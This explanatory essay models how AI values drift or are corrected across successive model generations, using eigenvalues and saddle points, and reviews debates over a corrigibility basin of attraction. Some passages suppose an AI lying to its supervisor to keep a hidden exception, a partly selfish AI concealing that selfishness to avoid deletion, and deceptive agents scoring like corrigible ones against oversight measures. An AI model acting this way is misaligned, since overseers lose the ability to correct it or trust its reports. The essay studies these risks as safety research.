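# Uneven correction of values across AI generations: contraction, expansion and saddle points

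## How values pass between AI generations, and what a saddle point is

AI developers increasingly use existing models to build new ones. A model may write training examples for its successor, grade the successor's answers or design the training procedure, and it can pass on its own values in any of these ways. Each model in the chain is one generation. If the first generation's values differ a little from what its developers intended, the difference may shrink with each generation, grow, or shrink in most respects and grow in a few. This last case, uneven correction, is hard to notice because most measurements improve while the models' values slowly move away from the intended ones.

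Such handovers already happen in part. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that frontier models contribute to the development of their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, although people still set the research directions. In a more direct case, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to fix the checkpoint's alignment failures. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods within 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

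A developer who has seen the intended values survive three or four handovers still needs to know whether they will survive thirty. A good score after one handover is not enough to predict this. The 65% compares a single model before and after training, but the developer needs to compare each generation's error with the next one's. Anthropic also acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The company worries that, in the long run, rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

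### Values as points, handovers as a map

A value vector is a list of numbers describing what a model favours, one per dimension. One dimension might describe how readily the model accepts correction, and another might describe how it weighs a user's wishes against a stranger's safety. The list includes dimensions that nobody measures.

Treating values as points in a space is a contestable assumption. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 language models on ten values from social psychology and concluded that no single static vector describes a model, because its answers vary between repeated queries and form a distribution. The natural way to study drift is to follow the centre of that distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found that value profiles differed between successive releases in the same model family.

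The transmission map, F, turns one generation's value vector into the next one's. It covers everything that happens at a handover: the data the old model writes, the grades it gives, the human feedback and the outside text. It may include channels that nobody designed. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, generate datasets containing only number sequences. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to like owls too. Cloud, Le and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning* that misalignment can pass the same way, but only between models that share a base model.

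A fixed point is a value vector that the map leaves unchanged. The analysis assumes that the intended values, v\*, are a fixed point, so a model with exactly those values would pass them on unchanged. It also assumes that the map stays the same from one handover to the next. This is not guaranteed in practice, because developers constantly change their methods. The error of a generation is the difference between its value vector and v\*.

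### The linear rule

A generation with error e has the values v\* + e, so its successor has the values F(v\* + e). If F is smooth and e is small, then

F(v\* + e) = F(v\*) + J e + terms of the order of e².

Since v\* is a fixed point, F(v\*) is just v\*. Subtracting v\* from both sides and dropping the small terms leaves

next error ≈ J × present error.

J is the Jacobian, a square table. The entry in row i and column j is how much the next generation's i-th number changes for each unit of error in the present generation's j-th number.

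In a model with only two value numbers, the Jacobian might have 0.85 in both diagonal places and 0.35 in the other two. An error of (1, 0) then becomes (0.85, 0.35) in the next generation. The handover has corrected some of the error in the first number but introduced an error in the second, which makes it hard to see how the error will change over later generations. Errors of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are simpler to follow because they keep their direction. The first becomes (1.2, 1.2), which is 1.2 times as large, and the second becomes (0.5, −0.5), which is half as large.

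Directions that the Jacobian preserves in this way are its eigendirections, and the factors 1.2 and 0.5 are its eigenvalues. Eigendirections are useful because every other error in this example can be split into a part along each one, and each handover multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue. For instance, the error (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). At each handover, the part along (1, 1) grows by 20% and the part along (1, −1) shrinks by 50%.

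An eigendirection is contracting if its eigenvalue is below 1 in size and expanding if it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue means the handover overcorrects, so the error changes sign each time. Eigenvalues can come in complex pairs, in which case the error circles as it shrinks or grows. In both cases, size alone still determines whether the error dies out. In the example, each eigendirection combines the two value numbers, so the error that grows is a joint error in both.

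### Thirty generations in two directions

The chain is easier to follow if we measure the error along the two eigendirections. Suppose the first model has an error of 1 in the contracting direction and 0.01 in the expanding one.

| Generation | Contracting direction (× 0.5) | Expanding direction (× 1.2) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.017 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
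| 10 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 30 | about 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The total error falls for six generations, to about a thirtieth of its initial value, and a developer who stopped measuring there would report a success. The error then grows, and by generation 26 it is larger than it was in the first model. The final value of 2.4 is probably too large for the linear rule to be accurate. It shows that the chain has moved away from the saddle point, but not where it will end up, because the terms dropped from the derivation may stop the growth somewhere else.

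How long the departure takes depends on the initial error and the eigenvalue. An error of size s in a direction with eigenvalue λ reaches size 1 after ln(1/s) / ln(λ) generations. With s = 0.01 and λ = 1.2, that takes 26 generations, rounded up. If the first model were a hundred times more accurate in the expanding direction, the error would still reach size 1 by generation 51. With the original error and λ = 1.05, it would take 95 generations.

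The amount of change a developer sees also depends on which earlier model they compare against. If they compare each generation only with its predecessor, the smallest change of the run, about 0.008, comes between generations 7 and 8, when the chain is already moving away from the saddle point. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models that improve themselves in cycles, instead measures drift from the initial model, so that noisy changes between cycles cannot hide a long-term trend. That works well if the initial model had the right values, but in the example it did not. By generation 10 the chain is about 1 unit away from the first model, and nearly all of that distance is correction that the developer wanted.

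### Attractors, saddles and exceptional starting points

A fixed point with only contracting directions is an attractor. Every sufficiently small error around it dies out, and the set of starting points from which a chain ends up there is its basin of attraction. A fixed point with both contracting and expanding directions is a saddle, even if only one direction expands. Whether all small errors die out therefore depends on the size of the largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius. The name "saddle" comes from the shape of a horse's saddle, where a marble rolls towards the middle from the front or back but rolls off at the sides.

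A chain can approach a saddle point and stay there if its error in the expanding direction is exactly zero. Multiplying that error by 1.2 each generation leaves it at zero, while the error in the contracting direction shrinks. In the two-dimensional example, the starting points that meet this condition form a line. With a hundred dimensions and three expanding directions, they form a 97-dimensional surface, but a randomly chosen starting point still has zero probability of landing exactly on it. Even a chain that started there would not stay in practice. If chance variation in one training run adds an error of 0.001 in the expanding direction, that error reaches 1 within 38 generations at the same rate of growth.

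A saddle point is a problem only when it is at the intended values. In *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026) worked out a theoretical case in which it is elsewhere. They follow two quantities through repeated distillation, the training of a smaller student model on a larger teacher's outputs. The first is the model's overall tendency to refuse requests. The second, K, is its ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones. At K = 0, the model treats both kinds alike. This is a fixed point, because a teacher without that ability cannot pass it on to its student.

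Near K = 0, and with no overall leaning towards refusal, each generation multiplies K by about 1 − a + γ, where a is the share of the ability that a student loses by being smaller and γ is the strength of the teacher's influence. If a is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the factor is 0.9, so the point is an attractor and the chain ends up unable to recognise a hazard. If a is only 0.05, the factor is 1.05 and the point becomes a saddle. Each generation then enlarges differences in K and shrinks errors in the refusal tendency to a tenth of their size. Du and colleagues treat generations as continuous, so the dividing line in their equations is 0 instead of 1. The data they use concern the trade-off between answering and refusing within one model, so the behaviour over generations remains a prediction.

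### Is there a basin around the intended values?

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a reason to expect an attractor. A corrigible agent, in his broad sense, helps its overseer find and correct the agent's mistakes, keeps the overseer informed and leaves the overseer in control. Christiano observes that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist or drift further. In the terms above, the eigenvalue is 1 at best.

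A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, because it knows the overseer would want that understanding to improve. The error therefore shrinks over successive generations, and nearby starting points lead to the same result. Developers only need to get the initial agent "close enough" to the overseer's preferences. Christiano compares such a chain to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

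The argument is strongest for errors about what the overseer wants. Errors in the willingness to be corrected are harder to fix, because correction depends on that willingness. Christiano expects these errors to shrink too, partly because the basic requirements are easy to learn. An agent needs no detailed model of a person to predict that the person does not want to be lied to, or wants the off button to work. He also concedes that some small changes to an agent would make it lose this willingness rather than recover it. His remedy is to design agents whose likely successors stay in the region where small errors are corrected. This accepts that expanding directions may exist and relies on the hope that ordinary errors will not point along them. That is demanding over a long chain, since an error of one part in a hundred was enough to cause failure in the two-dimensional example.

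Christiano called his own argument informal, and Jeremy Gillen has since disputed it in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Max Harms argued for a similar basin in *0. CAST* (2024) but later found a critical flaw in the basin metaphor.

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, raised a different problem, that human overseers may be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, reward moral certainty over doubt, or fail to see which new experiences and self-modifications are dangerous. An overseer and a perfectly corrigible AI would then together form an agent with distorted preferences, and correcting the AI towards the overseer wouldn't fix the overseer's errors. Concluding that the combination is safe requires assuming a second broad basin, around the overseer's true values. If that basin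 exists, it would equally help other approaches, such as building an AI to learn human values and act on them directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage. Dai asked whether such a basin exists and how anyone could find out.

One commenter in the thread defended Christiano by arguing that every successor looks to the same overseers instead of to its predecessor's version of their wishes, so an error would last only if each successor made it again. This is a good reason to expect small eigenvalues wherever the overseers' wishes stay the same. The argument is weaker if the models gradually change what the overseers want, which the commenter thought unlikely. Another commenter doubted that "true values" means anything unless reflection converges on them. On that view, v\* would be undefined if there were no basin.

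Abram Demski's reply bears most directly on uneven correction. He guessed that there is a broad basin if people are "appropriately careful", and added that it is "very thin along some dimensions, but very thick along some other dimensions". Being careful might mean building a system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its current best idea of what a mistake is. If it starts close enough to the right principles, it could remove mistakes faster than it introduces them. This did not reassure Dai, because almost nobody was working on the philosophical side of the problem. Without more care, he wrote, people would have to be lucky enough for the basin to be thick along every dimension.

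A point can have a thin basin of attraction in some direction without being a saddle. The basin's thickness is the size of error the chain can tolerate, and the eigenvalue is the rate at which a small error changes. Suppose that in one direction an error of e becomes 0.5e + 50e³ at the next handover. Tiny errors roughly halve each time, so the point is an attractor in that direction, but the basin ends at 0.1. An error of 0.09 shrinks to about 0.081, while an error of 0.11 grows to about 0.122. A developer facing a thin direction can still aim for a sufficiently accurate first model and careful handovers. In an expanding direction, only a perfect first model and perfect handovers would be enough, so the chain needs a different transmission map. Developers have to check each direction separately, and researchers disagree on whether having many dimensions makes an expanding one likely.

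## Do many dimensions make a saddle likely?

The intended values are an attractor only if errors shrink in every eigendirection. If errors grow in just one, the values are a saddle point instead. A value vector may have thousands of dimensions, so growth in at least one direction can seem almost inevitable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in an online post in 2020. Other researchers disputed it in the comments, mostly over how much the directions depend on one another.

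### A million conditions joined by AND

Byrnes questioned Christiano's claim that corrigible agents sit in a broad basin of attraction. He pictured a corrigible algorithm as a point in a space with a million dimensions, such as a neural network with a million parameters. For the claim to hold, something has to pull the algorithm back if it drifts away from corrigibility along any one of those dimensions. Each dimension adds another condition, which makes the claim less likely. Byrnes thought that a million such conditions made it look very improbable, though he allowed that this intuition might be misleading.

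He gave no probabilities, but they are easy to supply. Suppose each direction has a 0.999 chance of contracting, independently of the others.

| Number of directions | Chance that all contract | Average number that expand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10,000 | about 0.00005 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 1,000 |

With 10,000 directions, an average of 9,990 contract. If exactly ten expand, a developer who tests 100 directions at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten. In a million dimensions, an attractor would have at least a 50% chance only if each direction's chance of expanding were at most about one in 1.4 million.

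Byrnes also worried that a system might recover from drift along any one of several dimensions but not from drift along all of them at once. For example, drift along one dimension could damage its grasp of what people want, along another its grasp of how people communicate, and along a third its monitoring of itself. The Jacobian with 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.35 off it behaves like this. An error in one number shrinks to 0.85 of its size in that number, but equal errors in both grow by 20%. Correction therefore has to work along the eigendirections, which combine the axes, and not just along each of the million axes separately.

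### Why the directions are not independent

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the assumption of independence. He illustrated the mistake with a mock proof that valleys hardly ever occur. At the lowest point of a valley, the ground must be level towards the north, the north-east and every other direction, which makes infinitely many conditions. Yet valleys are common, because the same geological processes shape the ground in every direction. On smooth ground, a point that is level towards the north and the east is also level in all other directions.

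Dependence between directions can greatly change the chance that all of them contract. Suppose each of 1,000 directions has a 0.999 chance of contracting. If the directions are independent, the chance that all of them contract is 0.37. If they either all contract or all expand, it is 0.999. If exactly one always expands, but which one is uncertain, it is zero. The individual chances alone give no reason to assume independence.

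Turner also doubted that all million dimensions matter, because most possible changes to a working system make it worse. Learning and self-modification should therefore produce changes in relatively few directions, and the basin only has to cover those. With 50 relevant directions instead of 1,000, even the calculation that treats directions as independent gives 0.95. Byrnes replied that an AI could have an enormous variety of insights over its working life, each changing it differently. Turner agreed that the number was large but said it was still small compared with the number of false insights the AI could have, and Byrnes accepted that.

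In a long chain of generations, errors have to stay almost entirely within those few directions. Suppose an error of one part in a million enters an expanding direction with eigenvalue 1.2. It grows to only about 0.0002 after 30 generations, but reaches 1 by generation 76. Turner's point may therefore be too weak for a long chain, even if it is good enough for a short one.

Turner gave a further reason to expect stability. A person offered a pill that makes them slightly more willing to murder should refuse it, even for a large reward, because it would also make them more willing to take the next one. A corrigible agent should refuse changes to its own values for the same reason. Byrnes answered that harmful changes are rarely recognizable in advance. Someone might read an article about a comatose patient, start thinking about consciousness, and end up finding murder slightly less bad. By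 then they would no longer want to undo the change.

### One argument for every direction

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, thought that Byrnes's argument would make risky AI extremely improbable too. A risky AI can also drift along a million dimensions, and something would have to pull it back towards riskiness along each of them. Shah added that even 1 + 1 = 2 is an infinite conjunction, since the sum must not be 3, must not be 4, and so on, yet nobody doubts it because one proof covers every case. He read Christiano's argument as a proof of this sort, because an agent that wants to help its overseer has the same reason to correct a flaw along any dimension.

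If, for example, there is a 70% chance that one mechanism corrects errors in every direction, the chance of an attractor is at least 70%, regardless of the number of dimensions. One such mechanism is plain imitation of data that come partly from outside the chain, which shrinks errors in every direction that the outside data supervise.

A commenter called Vaniver accepted the point about addition but doubted that it carried over to corrigibility. There is no general proof that only one person uses the name Vaniver. Someone would have to check everybody, and the claim gets less plausible as the population grows. Similarly, if the dimensions of a system differ from one another, a claim that it has an attractor has to be checked in each dimension and gets less plausible as dimensions are added. Two axes of physical space are interchangeable, but swapping the weights in a neural network changes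 what the network does. Vaniver thought attractors were easy to expect in any number of dimensions in a world with only gravity, but not in a random force field. Shah agreed that extra dimensions make an attractor less plausible, but not that they make it implausible.

Vaniver then separated two claims that the discussion had treated as one. The first is that corrigibility is a stable attractor, because a corrigible AI notices and repairs its own small lapses. The second is that the attractor's basin is broad, because a partly corrigible AI will help people make it fully corrigible, which leaves no dead ends near the right design. Eigenvalues can determine whether there is a stable attractor, but not how broad its basin is.

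Vaniver thought a single argument could plausibly cover all small lapses, but was less likely to cover every gap in a half-right definition of corrigibility. Shah answered that counting dimensions is the wrong way to reason about an intelligent agent's choices. He gave the example that most ways of handling a glass would break it, yet the glasses in his house are not all broken. He also saw no reason to expect people to get the definition wrong in a million different ways.

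Byrnes disputed even the stable attractor. He imagined a corrigible AI that learns how much its supervisor loves her best friend and comes to care about the friend directly. It decides to do whatever the supervisor wants unless she tries to hurt the friend. This exception would almost never matter, but the AI would defend it, and might lie about it if she asked for complete obedience. If each generation passes such an exception on unchanged, its eigenvalue is 1, which is already too large for an attractor. If the exception also makes the next generation less open to correction, the eigenvalue could be larger.

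Shah saw this as a general problem of keeping goals stable. An AI built to make money could also reason its way into working for nothing. He expected stability to improve with intelligence, just as an adult, unlike a toddler, would avoid pressing buttons that scramble the brain. Byrnes replied that an AI might become dangerous before it is intelligent enough to keep its goals stable.

The disagreement would largely disappear if developers had a reliable measure of corrigibility. When a model learns to predict text, every wrong prediction leads to an update that makes the error less likely, so the number of dimensions is no obstacle. Byrnes said that training against a perfect measure of corrigibility would work equally well, and that he would then accept the basin. When Shah asked why the argument would not also rule out goal-directed or powerful AI, Byrnes answered that developers can measure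 whether a system achieves goals, so training can keep it goal-directed. He knew of no such measure for riskiness, and thought that a risky system might become more or less risky as it grew more powerful. Corrigibility is hard to measure because it depends on motives, and a deceptive agent can take the same actions as a corrigible one and get the same score. Byrnes thought a good measure would have to look inside the model, and no reliable measure of that kind exists. Without one, the basin depends on the AI's ability to monitor itself, which drift can also damage.

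### How large random systems lose stability

Vaniver's random force field has a well-developed mathematical theory. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied whether large ecosystems would be stable. Computer simulations had suggested that such systems become unstable as they grow more complex, according to *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition* (2015). Ecologists seldom knew enough about how species interact to calculate stability directly, so May treated the interactions as random numbers.

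*Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index* (Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko, 2020) restates May's model. Each of N quantities returns to equilibrium at a rate μ when left alone. The others affect it with random strengths that average zero and have standard deviation σ. May concluded that the system changes sharply from stable to unstable when σ√N exceeds μ.

The circular law explains the sharpness. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, so each one is a point on a plane. When N is large, the eigenvalues of a random interaction matrix spread evenly over a disc of radius σ√N. The tendency to return to equilibrium moves the disc's centre to −μ. The system is stable as long as the whole disc stays to the left of zero. *What drives transient behaviour in complex systems?* (2017) points out that the disc can cross zero either because it grows or because its centre moves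 to the right.

May's quantities change continuously, whereas AI generations come in steps, so for handovers the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around zero. Suppose each of n value numbers keeps a share c of its own error at a handover, and that the cross-effects between them are random, with average zero and standard deviation s. The eigenvalues then fill a disc with centre c and radius s√n. The point of the disc farthest from zero is at c + s√n, so all directions contract if, roughly,

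c + s√n < 1.

The square root comes from how random effects add up. An error of length 1 contributes an error of typical size s, with random sign, to each of the n numbers. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared components, so the combined error has length about s√n.

| Dimensions (n) | Largest s if c = 0.5 | Largest s if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
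| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

In 10,000 dimensions, random cross-effects of just over 0.005 are enough to create an expanding direction, even when c = 0.5 and every number loses half of its own error at each handover. A developer who measured the cross-effects one at a time could easily dismiss them as noise.

This partly supports Byrnes, because more dimensions do make an attractor harder to achieve. But the transition is very different from the one in his conjunction, because a modest change in s takes the system from almost certainly having no expanding direction to almost certainly having several. If n is 100 and s is 0.04, the disc reaches only to 0.9, and all directions very probably contract. If s is 0.06, the disc reaches 1.1 and about 6% of the eigenvalues lie outside the boundary, so about six directions expand and 94 contract. The outcome depends on which side of the threshold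 the system is on, and n alone does not determine that.

### How structure changes the threshold

Real handovers are unlikely to have random cross-effects between every pair of value numbers. A model's tone of voice, for example, might have little to do with how it weighs the interests of strangers. If each number responds to only 25 others, chosen at random, the radius is about s√25, however many numbers there are. In 10,000 dimensions with c = 0.5, the largest safe s is then about 0.1, compared with 0.005 when every pair interacts.

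The problem disappears if influence runs only one way, meaning that the value numbers can be ordered so that each affects only those after it. The eigenvalues are then the shares of their own errors that the numbers keep, however strong the cross-effects are. Cross-effects can make an eigenvalue larger only through a loop, in which an error eventually feeds back into itself.

Even so, errors in a system with one-way influence can grow before they shrink. For example, if two numbers each keep half of their own error at each handover, and the second also adds twice its error to the first, an error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125). The error eventually dies out, so the system is an attractor, but after one handover it looks like a saddle. The formulas in *What drives transient behaviour in complex systems?* imply that some errors in May's model also grow at first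 once the disc's radius exceeds about 0.71μ, although the system stays stable until the radius reaches μ.

Structure can also make stability harder to achieve, because effects with a common sign add up, while random effects mostly cancel. If every value number adds the same small share m of its error to every other number, an equal error in all of them has the eigenvalue c + m(n − 1). With c = 0.5 and 10,000 dimensions, this exceeds 1 when m is just over 0.00005, a hundredth of the limit for random effects. A common cause in a handover could produce this pattern. For instance, if a model grades its successor a little too generously on everything, its errors could reinforce one another across many dimensions.

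The gravity in Vaniver's comparison is the helpful kind of common cause. If outside supervision pulls equally strongly on the whole value vector, it reduces both c and s. In the case with n = 100 and s = 0.06, halving c and s moves the edge of the disc from 1.1 to 0.55. This is the mathematical version of Shah's single argument, and it works only if the pull reaches every direction.

### Saddles with only a few expanding directions

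May started from a given equilibrium. Ben Arous and colleagues considered all the equilibria of a large nonlinear system and calculated how many are stable on average. In their model, a steady force pulls every coordinate towards zero while random interactions push it in other directions. The parameter m is the strength of the pull relative to the interactions. When m is above 1, the system has one equilibrium on average, and it is stable. When m is below 1, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the stable share shrinks exponentially.

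When m is slightly below 1, most of the unstable equilibria are unstable in only a small share of directions. For m = 0.9 and 1,000 dimensions, with interactions that are half "gradient" (pushing the system downhill on a fixed landscape) and half circulating, the formulas give tens of thousands of equilibria. Fewer than one in a million of them is stable, and a typical one is unstable in about 19 of the 1,000 directions. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that such points can hold a system nearby for a long time because so many directions lead towards them. A chain of models near such a point would look healthy by most measurements.

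The number of stable equilibria also depends on the kind of interaction. At m = 0.9, they become plentiful only when the gradient part supplies more than about 93% of the interactions' strength. A handover that always lowers one fixed score is a gradient system, as training against Byrnes's perfect measure of corrigibility would be. Handovers may also contain circulating influences. For example, a model could shift the opinions of its overseers, whose feedback could then shape the next model.

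In a pure gradient system, the likelihood of a saddle depends on how far downhill the process has gone. A small downhill step reduces an error in directions where the landscape curves upwards and enlarges it in directions where the landscape curves downwards. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) calculates the share of downward-curving directions at the flat points of a random landscape, where the slope is zero. At average height the share is typically half. It falls as the points get lower, and below a certain height typical flat points are minima, with no downward-curving directions. Nine-tenths of the way down from average height to that level, about 2% of directions still curve downwards. The claim that nearly every flat point in a high-dimensional landscape is a saddle is therefore not true at every height.

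Bray and Dean's calculation also shows that it can be misleading to treat the signs of the eigenvalues as independent. In a standard random symmetric matrix, the logarithm of the chance that all N eigenvalues are positive falls in proportion to N², rather than in proportion to N as it would for N independent coin tosses. But in a random landscape, all the eigenvalues tend to shift upwards together at lower points, so minima are much more common than would be expected from the matrix alone.

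The size of the region matters too. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) study a region that grows with the number of dimensions. Flat points of every kind become exponentially rare if the region grows slowly enough, but if it grows fast enough, different kinds dominate at different heights.

All these results concern typical points in random systems, and the intended values are not a typical point. Developers design handovers to preserve them, which should make errors contract more often than at a random equilibrium. On the other side, Byrnes argued that people choose the intended values for their content, not because the handover is stable there, and that a randomly chosen longitude and latitude is unlikely to be the bottom of a valley. Which consideration is stronger depends on how much of the value vector the handover's design takes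 into account.

### A saddle on the border of the basin

Roger Dearnaley, who has argued online that alignment has a basin of attraction, accepts that there is a saddle but places it elsewhere, on the border of the aligned basin. When a commenter asked him about a model that is partly aligned, partly selfish, and wise enough to hide its selfishness, Dearnaley answered that selfishness makes sense for living things because they evolved, but has no justification in something people built. He compared an AI to a spider's web, which serves the spider and has no defence against being eaten by it. An AI that cares mostly about people and is only slightly selfish should recognise the selfishness as a flaw and fix it, or let people do so. A much more selfish AI might reject the argument and rebel. The balance point lies somewhere between these two cases.

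The commenter thought that even a partly selfish agent would be more likely to protect its selfishness than to remove it, especially if it expected its developers to delete it when they found out. Neither of them had evidence about how real models behave in this situation. They disagreed about how close the border lies to the intended values.

A basin can have an attractor at its centre and a saddle on its border. In the earlier example of a thin basin, an error of e becomes 0.5e + 50e³, and zero is the attractor. An error of 0.1, at the edge of the basin, stays at 0.1, so this is a second fixed point, with an eigenvalue of 2 in this direction. If all other directions contract at that point, it is a saddle.

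| Saddle at the intended values | Saddle on the border of their basin |
|---|---|
| Almost any error, however small, eventually grows | Small enough errors die out |
| A more accurate first model only delays the departure | A more accurate first model can prevent it |
| The transmission map has to change | The chain has to start inside the border and stay there |

A developer could confuse the two, because a chain near the border changes slowly. In the example, an error of 0.099 is still 0.092 after three handovers, then falls quickly to 0.038 after seven. An error of 0.101 grows to 0.108 after three handovers. Both chains seem almost stationary at first, though one is returning to the intended values and the other is leaving them. Finding a growing error somewhere in value space therefore does not show that the intended values themselves are a saddle.

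### Which directions to count

The total number of dimensions does not by itself determine how likely a saddle is. But to argue that a chain is stable, it is not enough to show that a correcting mechanism works in most directions. The more directions there are, the less reasonable it is to assume that the remaining ones will contract by luck. Suppose a well-understood mechanism is certain to correct 9,990 of 10,000 directions, and each of the other ten has an independent 0.9 chance of contracting. The chance of an attractor is then about 0.35. All of the uncertainty comes from those ten directions, so adding another million that are certain to be corrected would not change this probability.

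Jeremy Gillen counts something closer to those ten in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, where he considers how an AI's design could still go wrong after passing every test its developers can run. He compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake, although it will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can easily find and fix leaks on the lake, but they have to work out the storm's effects in advance. For an AI, the storm is the period after it has helped to redesign itself and thought hard about its own goals. Gillen found so many possible hidden flaws that he considers this route almost certain to fail. He admits that the estimate is very rough, since a search for flaws can produce implausible ones, and a designer attached to the intended mechanism can miss real ones.

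His count is more useful than the number of parameters because it leaves out the directions that testing has already dealt with. But a hidden flaw may shrink, persist or grow at the next handover, so even an accurate count would not give the eigenvalues. They depend on what each successor learns from its predecessor and from people.

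## Deriving the rate of correction in each direction

Once a training recipe specifies how much a successor learns from its predecessor and how much from people, the eigenvalues are fixed, and for a simple recipe they can be calculated. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed a chain in which each model learns from a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's output. They studied image generators rather than values, but the same calculation works for any numbers that training adjusts.

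### Fitting a successor to two kinds of data

In this recipe, developers keep a fixed set of real data and add λ model-generated examples for every real example. They then train the next model, starting from the previous one, to maximize the probability of the whole mixture. If several solutions are equally good, they use the one closest to the previous model.

With unlimited data, the model that best fits the real data is a fixed point. It already fits the real data as well as it can, and no other model could fit its output better than it does, so training on a mixture of the two does not change it. For a chain of AI models, this point matches the intended values only if the outside data express those values correctly.

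Suppose the predecessor has a small error e and the successor ends up with an error e′. The outside data pull the successor towards zero error with strength A e′. The model-made data pull it towards the predecessor's error with strength λB(e′ − e). A and B are matrices of curvatures, which describe how sharply the fit worsens as a model moves away from the best one in each direction. A is for the outside data and B is for an equal amount of model-made data. Training stops where the pulls cancel:

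A e′ + λB(e′ − e) = 0.

Moving the terms in e to the other side gives (A + λB) e′ = λB e, and therefore

e′ = (A + λB)⁻¹ λB e.

The matrix that multiplies e is the Jacobian. Bertrand and colleagues obtained it by differentiating the condition for a best fit, so it is exact at the fixed point.

### The supervision ratio

In an eigendirection of this Jacobian, A has the same effect as B multiplied by some number r. This number is the supervision ratio. It measures how strongly outside data fix the direction, divided by how strongly an equal amount of model-made data fix it. Replacing A with rB gives (r + λ)B e′ = λB e, so

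eigenvalue = λ / (r + λ).

| Supervision ratio (r) | Eigenvalue at λ = 1 | Generations to halve an error | Eigenvalue at λ = 10 | Generations to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | less than 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 14 | 0.995 | 139 |
| 0 | 1 | never | 1 | never |

For a good image generator, r is close to 1 in every direction. Its output closely resembles the real data, so real and generated data constrain each direction about equally well. All errors then shrink at nearly the same rate, λ / (1 + λ).

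Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) derived the same rate more simply in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. In their model, each generation is a weighted average of a fixed outside distribution, with weight α, and the previous generation, with weight 1 − α. The error is therefore multiplied by 1 − α each generation and keeps its direction. If there are λ model-made examples for each outside one, α is 1 / (1 + λ), and the two formulas agree.

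The outside examples and the model-made ones may cover very different subjects. Suppose 4% of the outside examples show how to treat a frustrated customer, compared with 1% of the model-made ones. If each relevant example carries the same weight, r is 4 in that direction. Another direction might concern whether a model working alone on a long task reports its own mistakes. If 0.05% of the outside examples bear on this, compared with 1% of the model-made ones, r is 0.05. At λ = 1, one handover removes 80% of the error in how the model treats frustrated customers, but only 5% of the error in how it reports its mistakes.

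Model-made data can also set a model's values in directions that nobody expects the data to affect, as the number sequences that passed on a liking for owls did. Developers would have no reason to add outside data about owls to those sequences, so r could be close to zero in that direction without anyone noticing.

### A guarantee that depends on the worst-supervised direction

Bertrand and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the chain is certain to be stable near the fixed point. It uses three constants:

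- α is the weakest curvature that the real data provide in any direction.
- ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best possible model.
- L limits how much the curvature can vary from one data point to another.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a smooth fit near the best model and an α above zero. If

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2,

then one handover multiplies the length of any small error by at most

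λ(α + εL) / (α − λ(α + εL)),

which is below 1. A chain that starts close enough to the fixed point therefore converges to it. The proof also requires Lε to be smaller than α, so that training has only one solution nearby. The guarantee is stronger than eigenvalues below 1, because it also rules out errors that grow for a few generations before they shrink.

Since α is the curvature in the weakest direction, one poorly supervised direction can weaken or remove the guarantee. If Lε is 0.01 and α is 1, the guarantee holds for λ up to about 0.49. If the curvature in a single direction drops to 0.02, the limit falls to 0.33. If it drops to 0.01 or less, there is no guarantee at any λ, even if the data firmly determine thousands of other directions.

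The fixed point is not necessarily a saddle when the condition fails. Bertrand and colleagues left open whether a limit like theirs is necessary. With unlimited data, the eigenvalue λ / (r + λ) is below 1 for every finite λ if r is positive, so small errors eventually die out even when λ is well beyond the theorem's limit.

Their experiments partly agree with this. They repeatedly retrained image generators on small pictures of objects and on photographs of faces. On the object pictures, a generator called EDM stayed stable at every λ they tried up to 1, which is at least twice the theorem's limit. On the faces, it was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. All the generators they tested deteriorated when trained only on their own output.

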